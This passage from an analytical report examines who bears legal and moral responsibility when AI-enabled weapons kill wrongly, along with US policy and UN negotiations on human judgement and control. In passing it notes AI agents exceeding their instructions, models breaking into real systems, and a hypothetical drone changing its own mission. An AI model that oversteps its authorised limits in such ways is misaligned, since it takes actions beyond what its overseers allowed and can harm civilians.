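3. The commander is not responsible either, because orders influence the weapon's choices but do not determine them.
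4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment and a machine cannot suffer.
5. There is no other candidate.

It follows that using such weapons is wrong. Sparrow compares them to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not control them, but understand too little to deserve punishment. An army could declare the commanding officer responsible, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair to the officer.

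The argument depends on how autonomous the weapon is. If its behaviour is only slightly unpredictable, Sparrow accepts that it resembles long-range artillery, where the officer who fires the gun is responsible for shells that go astray. Requiring a person to approve every strike would also avoid the problem for a while, but a version of it returns when that person relies on AI to interpret the scene. His example is a fighter pilot who sees other aircraft as icons that software has already labelled friend or foe.

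### Replies to the argument

The most obvious reply is that somebody chose to send the weapon. Himmelreich (2019) uses this in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* to deny the premise about the commander. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in all similar situations after a certain order, and in none of them without it. The commander of the drone over the valley controls whether it might hit anything at all, but not whether it hits the clinic, because in slightly different circumstances it would have hit something else or nothing.

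Himmelreich thinks control over the risk of a death is enough to make someone responsible for it. Suppose someone starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. That person doesn't control which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. A commander with good intentions may deserve no blame and still have to answer for the decision, like the head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers to save an injured climber when both the climber and a ranger end up dying.

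In *Law at the Speed of AI*, the lawyers Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about negligence. They argue that a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. AI agents have publicly exceeded their instructions before, so an organisation that deploys one cannot use their unpredictability as an excuse. This is a good answer to the manufacturer in Matthias's argument, at least in a civil lawsuit.

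In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) also deny the premise about the commander. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, armed abducted children in and around Uganda, and nobody doubts that he is responsible for the killings they carried out. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone who is not quite competent to use it, and Simpson and Müller think the same is true when the weapon is given to a machine.

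They also reject the demand that someone be to blame for every wrongful death. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods. If a seven-ton truck breaks a bridge rated for five, the driver is to blame. If the concrete contains too much sand, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years rainfall brings the bridge down, perhaps nobody is. Similarly, regulators would set a reliability standard for armed robots, engineers would meet it, and commanders would use the robots only in the conditions it covers. The standard might tolerate one attack on a civilian for every 100 on combatants, and nobody would be to blame for civilian deaths within that limit.

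Simpson and Müller allow killings for which nobody is responsible only if the robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and if the risk is as low as technology permits. Sparrow also accepts that wars involve accidents, but rejects weapons whose killings typically leave nobody responsible. The disagreement therefore narrows to how often machines kill the wrong people and whether anyone has measured it. There are still few good comparisons with human forces, so an army that called a civilian death an acceptable malfunction would often be guessing.

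Another reply is that a commander can accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, grant that neither the programmer nor the machine is responsible, and that blaming an unwilling officer would be unfair. But they argue that a president or general could sign a "blank check", agreeing to take the blame and any punishment for whatever the robots do. The signer would have a strong reason to test the robots thoroughly, and if nobody were willing to sign, the army should not use them.

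The proposal fits accountability to superiors well, since a ship's captain already answers for the acts of officers on board, but it fits criminal law badly because signing a form does not make someone guilty of war crimes. Consent may also be less free than it sounds, because Champagne and Tonkens would make accepting responsibility a non-negotiable condition of holding the post. An ambitious general might therefore sign without looking closely at the test results.

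Sparrow considers each candidate for responsibility in turn and rejects them all. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues instead that the military chain of command distributes responsibility among many people. On this view, the fact that no one person is fully responsible doesn't mean that nobody is responsible.

Sharing responsibility is realistic but easy to abuse. Suppose an engineer knew that a drone often failed to detect white cloth at dusk, a certifier skipped the dusk test to meet a deadline, and a commander launched at dusk without asking about it. Each made a modest mistake and can blame the other two. If the army had clearly assigned these duties beforehand, an investigator could show that each person neglected one. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further, arguing that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent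 institutional choice" and not from the technology. That is true of the skipped test, but it seems too strong for a rare error that careful testing would not have revealed.

### Blaming the nearest operator

An organisation can also fill the gap in responsibility by blaming the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, borrows a term from car design, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation.

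Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. But managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor, and the designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

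Elish's argument allows that operators can be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but so were people who had more influence over how the car behaved.

An analyst with 20 seconds to approve a strike, which is how some of +972 Magazine's sources described using Lavender, could end up in the same position. It would be fair to blame the analyst only for what they had the information, time and authority to prevent. Champagne and Tonkens's general at least agrees to the arrangement and can refuse to use the weapon, whereas a corporal at a screen usually can't refuse.

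### Command responsibility and machines

Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes their forces commit. Article 87 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to make commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their control. Article 86 adds that a subordinate's breach does not absolve a superior who had enough information to foresee it and failed to take feasible steps to prevent or repress it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court, sets out the conditions for criminal liability. The United States has ratified neither treaty, but the Pentagon's law of war manual recognises command responsibility.

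| Element | With human subordinates | With an AI subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| **Underlying crime** | Troops commit a war crime | The machine has no guilty mind, so it commits no crime |
| **Superior and subordinate** | The commander has authority over the troops, in law or in fact | The Protocol refers to "persons", and a court would have to stretch the Statute's "forces" |
| **Effective control** | The commander is actually able to prevent or punish crimes | The commander can ground the machine, or recall it if the link works, but cannot punish it |
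| **Knowledge** | The commander knew of the crimes, or should have known | Test results and earlier incidents could supply this |
| **Failure to act** | The commander did not take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes, punish them or report them to prosecutors | The commander could have restricted or withdrawn the machine, but prosecutors would have no offender to pursue |

The Rome Statute also requires that the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. A commander's distance from the troops can also affect liability. In 2018 the court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic. They found, among other things, that the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country. A commander whose drone was jammed could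 make a similar argument.

Most elements of command responsibility could be adapted to machines, but the requirement of an underlying crime could not. The doctrine makes a superior liable for somebody else's crime, and if a drone bombs a clinic by itself, there is no such crime. Judges have little room to change this, because the Rome Statute requires them to interpret crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy.

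Legislators could make it an offence to fail to prevent a machine from doing what would be a war crime if a person did it. Himmelreich uses a similar comparison to define a responsibility gap, which occurs when nobody is responsible for a machine's act but a person who did the same thing would be.

Command responsibility still applies when a human subordinate uses AI to commit a crime. If a lieutenant deliberately sends drones to bomb clinics and the colonel knows but does nothing, prosecutors can charge both. The doctrine fails only when AI replaces the human subordinate.

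### Recklessly using a weapon

Prosecutors could instead treat the drone as a weapon and the commander as the person who used it. They would need to prove that the commander, not the machine, had a guilty mind. For example, a commander might read test reports showing that a drone attacks surrendering soldiers a third of the time, then send it where soldiers are surrendering. Even without wanting them to die, the commander would have knowingly taken an unjustifiable risk.

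Whether a reckless attack on civilians is a war crime depends on the court. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In the 2003 trial judgment against Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general charged over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" includes recklessness. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and judges at the International Criminal Court have read this to exclude mere recklessness. An honest mistake about a target is not a war crime under either treaty. National law may go further. For example, an American court-martial can convict an officer of dereliction of duty for simple neglect.

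A commander may face less legal risk with a machine as a subordinate than with a person. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander who should have known that human troops were about to attack a clinic can be guilty of a war crime, but one who carelessly failed to find out that a drone was about to do the same probably isn't.

### A strike on the clinic

Suppose the launcher has parked beside the unmapped clinic and a strike kills the six people standing by the truck with their white cloth. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024) treats each person, decision and technology on the way to the use of force as a place where accountability can succeed or fail. For the clinic, the people involved would have to answer for different things under each model:

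| | Tool | Adviser | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator, or user of the advice** | Identifying the truck and overlooking the cloth | Passing on the advice without checking its age | Entering the orders correctly, if there is an operator at all |
| **Commander** | Ordering this strike | Ordering this strike on outdated advice | Launching the mission and setting limits that left out clinics |
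| **Certifier** | Approving software that may hide details | Approving a display that keeps old advice on screen | Approving a drone to choose targets without contact |
| **Developer** | Faults it did not disclose | The same, and how the software presents its advice | The same, and how the model interprets orders |
| **State** | The attack, if unlawful | The attack, if unlawful | The attack, if unlawful |

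If AI is treated as a tool, most of the blame falls on the soldier who misread the picture and the commander who gave the order. This is fair if the picture was clear and they had time to look. It is unfair if the software erased a white cloth while sharpening the image, because the soldier could not have known what was missing. In that case, whoever developed or certified the software should answer for the fault, if someone can prove it.

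Under the adjunct model, the commander still gives the order and is legally responsible for it, even though software selected what the commander saw. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) criticises the legal debate for concentrating on single autonomous weapons when many armies are combining people with AI. It calls for rules on war crimes that account for the resulting errors and assign responsibility correctly. For example, the company commander who shelled the clinic on ten-minute-old advice probably committed no war crime, because she believed that no civilians were nearby. But the law requires those who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and she did not check the new position.

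How much blame she deserves depends partly on whether the screen showed how old the advice was and whether her superiors gave her time to check it. If not, she may take blame that belongs to the designers and to the headquarters that set the pace. This danger is greater than under the tool model, because people who had no part in giving the order had more influence over it.

The subordinate model spreads blame the most and is the one under which command responsibility fails. Nobody chose the truck as a target, so the commander answers for the limits and the decision to launch, while the certifier's share grows because certification replaced a person's review of the strike. Drinkall concludes from his simulations that choosing one AI model over another is a choice about how much legal and moral risk to accept, so the buyer also bears some responsibility. If all of them did their jobs reasonably,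 a responsibility gap may remain.

Developers are often hard to hold liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded military suppliers from many lawsuits over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. Champagne and Tonkens note that the American military certifies equipment as fit for service, which shifts responsibility from the manufacturer to the operator. The June 2026 White House memorandum probably also shifts responsibility away from suppliers by denying them the power to disable their systems. On Matthias's reasoning, a company that hands over control of a properly described product is relieved of most of the responsibility for how the product behaves.

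The state's responsibility is the same in all three columns and does not require a guilty mind, so in principle it is the most dependable basis for compensating the victims' families. In practice, governments often deny the facts or avoid any court that could rule on them, and the US government has not accepted responsibility for the school in Minab. Compensation also does little to deter a careless officer, who will never pay any of it.

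### Records for an investigation

An investigator who arrived at the clinic a week later would find a crater and several people with reasons to blame the software. To apportion responsibility, the investigator would need:

- the original sensor data, as well as the software's interpretation of it
- the exact version of the model, its settings, and anything it had stored in memory
- what each person's screen showed, when they opened it, and which warnings they overrode
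- the commander's orders and limits, any later changes, and the time allowed for review
- test results and known faults, with proof of who received them

The last item can decide a case, because a commander who never saw the test results did not knowingly take the risk they revealed. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) recommends giving Danish commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the legal standard of a responsible commander. If commanders signed for this information, it would be harder for them to plead ignorance later.

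Ordinary computer logs would leave out much of this. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols for AI agents can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority to act. They propose a registry that ties every AI system to an identified legal person, with rules that software checks each time the system acts. An army could more simply record which officer authorised each mission and under whose delegated authority.

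Investigators would also need records of strikes that went well. Simpson and Müller compare armed robots to a malaria drug that sometimes causes hallucinations, since nobody can tell from one patient's hallucinations whether the drug is less safe than it should be. Suppose testers certified a drone on the basis that one strike in 100 would be wrongful, and four of its first 200 strikes were wrongful, twice the certified rate. Even if the certified rate were correct, chance alone would produce four or more wrongful strikes about one time in seven. Investigators would therefore have reason to look closer, but not proof that the testers were wrong.

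The drone should store its records on board while the enemy jams the link, then send them to someone outside the unit when contact returns, so that nobody under investigation can edit them. With the same model and the original data, investigators could rerun the episode many times, as Anthropic did after its models broke into real systems. If the drone fires at the clinic in 90 of 100 reruns, proper testing would probably have revealed the problem, and the certifier would have to explain why the drone was approved. If it fires once in 100, the strike looks more like an accident, unless someone had already seen that result and launched the drone anyway.

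## Which decisions law and policy keep for humans

Whether the commander who launched the drone and the official who certified it did their jobs depends partly on which decisions the rules assigned to them. American policy, the law of war and the texts under discussion at the United Nations all rely on human judgement, control or responsibility, which differ. Exercising judgement means deciding something, perhaps hours before the machine acts, while having control means being able to affect what the machine does. A person with responsibility must answer for the result, possibly without having exercised judgement or control.

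### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued in 2012. The latest published edition dates from January 2023. American policy does not prohibit developing or using weapons that choose their own targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, although some news reports have described it as a ban.

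The directive instead requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" "a flexible term", because the right amount of judgement may differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The requirement concerns broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, including whether the use will comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. It doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand, and a commander can make all of these decisions before launch.

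The categories in the Pentagon's directive suggest that it does not require a person to approve every target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that a human operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects its own. If a person had to approve every target, no autonomous weapon would be permitted, and the Pentagon would have no reason to write rules for such weapons.

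The drone over the valley could therefore meet the standard without consulting a human about the truck. Its commander would need to understand what it can and cannot do, and to judge beforehand that it could tell launchers from other vehicles well enough for its use to be lawful.

Much of the directive concerns testing. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. It must also complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Hepworth and colleagues' fictional evacuation vehicle continued past a limit when its message did not get through. A weapon that continued past the limits on an attack in the same way would fail the directive's test. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again.

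Covered weapons also need a senior review. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve a weapon before formal development begins. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

This is probably the strictest human check in the directive, but the officials judge a type of weapon rather than individual strikes. They can ask how often a drone mistakes farm trucks for launchers, but can't know that a clinic has opened in a particular valley. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need", which is most likely to arise during a war. Congress requires the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the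 lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

The directive doesn't cover mines, unarmed vehicles or software that is not part of a weapon. Maven can therefore propose thousands of targets without the senior review, while a type of drone that picks its own targets has to pass it twice. That makes sense if the danger lies in the machine that fires, but less sense if Davidovic is right that software which selects a commander's evidence can largely explain the strike.

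### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also ordered a review every year afterwards because AI is changing quickly.

The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions human oversight as such only to criticise America's competitors for having little regard for it. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An officer who grounds a drone after it has hit a clinic has taken corrective action, so a system could be controllable even if nobody had exercised any judgement about the strike.

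Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), published in early March, warned that a January Pentagon AI memo had apparently dropped the requirement for human judgement. But the Congressional Research Service still listed the requirement as policy when it updated its briefing later in March, so the memo does not seem to have changed the directive itself.

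Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the June order within a week. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host American bases. Those countries might then close the bases or their airspace. An adversary who understood this could deliberately cause such an attack by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon fielded too quickly. Gallego also doubted that anyone could analyse these risks properly in 90 days.

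He asked six questions and wanted answers within two weeks:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire
- whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries might use accidents to undermine American access to allied territory
- how it would balance speed against the risk of enemy manipulation
- what would protect civilians in host countries
- whether allies knew about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory
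- who was working on preventing and responding to civilian harm

The letter appeals mainly to military interest, which makes it harder for the Pentagon to dismiss than an argument about human dignity, because even a general who cares only about winning needs runways in other countries. Its first question also covers mistaken recommendations from decision-support systems, which the present directive does not.

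The Pentagon had published no new directive by late September, about three weeks after the deadline, according to Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua relaying a *Washington Post* investigation. None seems to have appeared since. The Pentagon could have changed its policy without publishing the text, but a 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons.

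### "Ultimate human responsibility"

Congress could also write a standard into law, which would prevent the Pentagon from revising it alone. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft defence authorization bill for 2027 refers to "ultimate human responsibility".

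This wording would stop an officer from blaming the software, but it reserves very few decisions for humans, because a commander can be responsible for a strike that a drone chose by itself. The word "ultimate" suggests that other people, or machines, may do most of the deciding. A law that required a person to judge each target would be much stricter, and would rule out missions like the drone's in the valley.

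The wording could still change after the panel approved it. Both houses must pass the same text and the president must sign it, and negotiators often revise or drop provisions before then.

### Who starts the action

Doctrine has less legal force than a directive but more influence on officers' daily work. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its joint targeting doctrine, the services' shared guidance for choosing and striking targets. According to a Russian summary of the story, Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), the Pentagon expects to give AI a more important role in targeting. The doctrine reportedly describes a future move from actions that people start to actions that AI starts under human control.

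Today an analyst might ask software to search a valley for launchers. Under the new arrangement, the software might detect a truck, send a second drone to look at it, open a target file and suggest a weapon before anyone asked it to search the valley. This does not fit the strict tool model, in which a person starts each use.

Whether the software fits the adjunct or the subordinate model depends on what "human control" means. If an officer must approve the strike, the software is an adviser. If the strike goes ahead unless an officer stops it, the software is a subordinate. Suppose a message about a planned drone strike on a truck arrives while the officer is dealing with a wounded soldier. Both rules give the officer the same formal power to say no, but if the officer doesn't respond, the drone attacks only if the strike didn't need approval.

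### What the law of war requires

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, binds armies regardless of their policies. It imposes three main duties on attackers. *Distinction* requires them to aim only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precaution* requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

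Additional Protocol I places the main precautionary duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It was not written with AI in mind, and none of these duties expressly requires a person to approve each strike. However, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a UN draft from December 2025, says the law "imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines", so an army can't discharge its duties by assigning them to a drone.

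Proportionality is the hardest duty to delegate, because deciding what is "excessive" takes judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. A commander can sometimes make that judgement in advance. Suppose launchers are shelling a crowded village, and the drone may strike them only in open fields at night, where she expects at most one farmer to be near any launcher. She can reasonably decide that destroying a launcher would justify that risk, and her judgement then covers every strike within those limits. If the area also includes a market with 40 people in it, no single judgement will fit both places, so she needs to shrink the area or decide about each target.

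One judgement before launch may be enough if the whole mission counts as a single attack. But if each strike counts as a separate attack, a commander who has lost contact cannot make the judgement when it is due. The second reading protects civilians better, because under the first, a week-long mission could rest on a decision made on its first morning.

The duty to cancel is hard to meet on either reading. A commander whose radio link is jammed cannot call off a strike on the clinic and does not know there is any reason to. She can meet the duty only indirectly, by sending a drone that reliably breaks off its attack when it detects signs of protected people, or by keeping missions so short and confined that the facts are unlikely to change.

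### Judgement and control at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts took over the discussions in 2017. The group's December 2025 draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which adds control to the judgement the Pentagon requires.

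The draft describes autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does, but explicitly includes weapons whose target parameters a person has set in advance. The drone in the valley would count as autonomous, even though its commander had restricted its targets to rocket launchers.

States should ensure human judgement and control over any weapon that can carry out strikes by itself. A person within a responsible chain of command should assess the legal obligations. People should limit the weapon's types of target, how long and over what area it operates, and how many strikes it can carry out by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to deactivate or destroy itself.

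The draft's wording varies in strength. It prohibits the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it describes human judgement and control as "needed", but it uses only "should" for the specific measures states are to take. A government could accept that judgement is needed and still claim that a limit on the number of strikes was unnecessary in its case.

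The draft is also vague about timing. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records that the chair asked states whether "context-appropriate" meant that people could sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the weapon selected a target. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate later denied that the references to control and human judgement create any new legal standard or require "constant direct human control" at every phase.

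The experts met formally for 30 days over three years, and much of the argument about these words came at the end. On the last day, in a closed meeting with the cameras off, American and Russian diplomats pushed through extensive deletions, according to Tan's account of the *Washington Post* investigation. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The deleted text included requirements that weapons operate predictably and reliably and that users consider ethics. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian agency's report on the same investigation, leads with the removal of a requirement that people review AI-selected targets.

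That last deletion matters most for the choice between the three models because it allows an armed drone to act as a subordinate when it is out of contact. A requirement for people to review every AI-selected target before a strike would prevent this.

The American position is odd, because NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, and the 2023 directive has provisions similar to several that the diplomats removed. The United States may object less to the standards than to accepting them internationally. The diplomats may also have been avoiding commitments that the revised directive will drop.

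The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report still has some value for supporters of human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says it affirms that human control and judgement are necessary for compliance with international law, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. But a week later Austria's delegate complained of important deletions and fundamental last-minute changes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

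### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The report went to a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, where states had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority at first backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. By Thursday evening, the conference text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

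By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the treaty's supporters had given up the word "protocol" and any guarantee that the result would be binding. Their text still said states would "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Each part of that phrase weakens the original proposal. "Elaborate" does not commit states to negotiating a treaty, "by consensus" gives every state a veto, and "an instrument" could be a voluntary document. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will not decide whether to make it binding until it has been drafted. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant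 step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for the outcome, but the two countries' stated positions differ. The United States preferred voluntary norms to new treaty prohibitions, while Russia maintained that existing law is enough. In September, Russia's delegate had agreed that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take, which would make the standard hard for any army to break.

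### States that want a treaty, and China

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the Convention, a little over half of its membership.

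About 30 countries have called for a complete ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Others prefer to prohibit some of these weapons and restrict the rest, as does the ICRC. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to targets that are military objectives "by nature".

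The ICRC's rule would let a drone attack by itself only targets that are military objectives by nature, such as a purpose-built rocket launcher. A farmer's truck with launch tubes bolted to the back is a military objective because of how somebody is using it, so a person would have to decide whether to attack it. That seems a sensible place for the line, because the software is likely to misjudge ordinary trucks, but it would also give rocket crews a good reason to use them.

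China's position is less clear. Its delegate welcomed the September report and supported further development of rules within the Convention, but wanted the next mandate to be acceptable to everyone. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), China joined Israel, Russia and the United States in 2025 in insisting that the definition keep the word "lethal", which most states wanted to delete.

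China has also defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly. Its papers of 2018 and 2022 list five basic characteristics: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its operation, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn to exceed what people expect of it. If a weapon must have all five, an off switch is enough to make it acceptable. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't turn off, so a ban on these terms would barely restrict China and would leave the drone in the valley legal.

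Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the Convention, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold thinks they will now have to. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not bind them either. It might still pressure companies and allies, as the mine ban did.

### Voluntary declarations

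Some governments have instead pursued political declarations, which are easier to agree on because they are not binding. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. A separate series of international summits began in The Hague in 2023. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending the 2026 summit signed its declaration, as Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

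The first summit also led to the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an expert body that the Dutch government initiated. Its 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, calls for building legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start and applying them throughout its life. Annett and Giordano also want to move human judgement to an earlier stage. The commission advises governments but cannot oblige anyone to follow its advice.

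*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that the United States and China are both abandoning initiatives meant to prevent the worst outcomes. The summit is good evidence for this. The American case is especially striking because Washington had launched its own declaration only three years earlier.

### Nuclear launch decisions

The broadest agreement among the major powers concerns nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control over decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement.

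The American commitment was broader than the one with China. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" matters because a president who has a few minutes to respond to a warning depends almost entirely on whatever produced it. The statement with China covers only the decision, so it would allow an AI to report 200 incoming missiles and recommend retaliation, as long as a person gave the order.

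The status of the American commitment is now less clear. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that prohibited national security agencies from using AI to remove the human from those same actions. The framework accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, which NSPM-11 rescinded in June 2026 along with its "associated guidance". The prohibition therefore seems to have lapsed, unless NSPM-11's classified annex restores it.

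The defence authorization act for 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This protects human control over the last steps before a launch better than human control over the warning that comes before them.

### Six decisions under three standards

The table compares the 2023 directive, the law of war and the December 2025 UN draft. The UN draft is the most specific of the three about what a machine may not do alone, but it is not binding, and diplomats weakened the later version.

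The UN draft, the directive and the law of war differ most clearly on changing the mission. Suppose the drone finds no launchers and calculates that attacking a bridge the rocket crews use would better protect the village. The UN draft would require a person to intervene before the drone took on that new task. The directive would require the drone to stay within its tested limits and the commander's intentions, which might or might not rule out the bridge. The law of war would require the bridge to be a lawful target, but it has no express rule about who may add it to the mission.

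| Decision | Directive 3000.09 | Law of war | UN draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing the objective** | A person, before launch | No express rule on who sets the mission, but every target must be a military one | Implicitly a person in the chain of command, before launch |
| **Setting limits** | A person, before launch | Those who plan or decide on the attack, before it and while they can still affect it | People, before launch, including limits on targets, time, area and number of strikes |
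| **Judging proportionality** | A person, who may do so before launch | Those who plan or decide on the attack, before it and again if the facts change | A person, at no stated time |
| **Approving each strike** | Not required for autonomous weapons; for semi-autonomous ones, a person selects the targets beforehand | Not expressly required | Not expressly required |
| **Changing the mission** | Not expressly reserved, but a weapon that cannot keep to its limits must break off or ask | Not expressly reserved | A person, before any significant change |
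| **Stopping** | A person or the weapon itself, when it cannot keep to its limits | People, as soon as it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful | A person, in good time, or the weapon itself |
| **Models permitted** | All three, but an armed subordinate needs senior review or a waiver | All three, if people can still carry out their duties | All three, but a subordinate may not significantly change its own mission |
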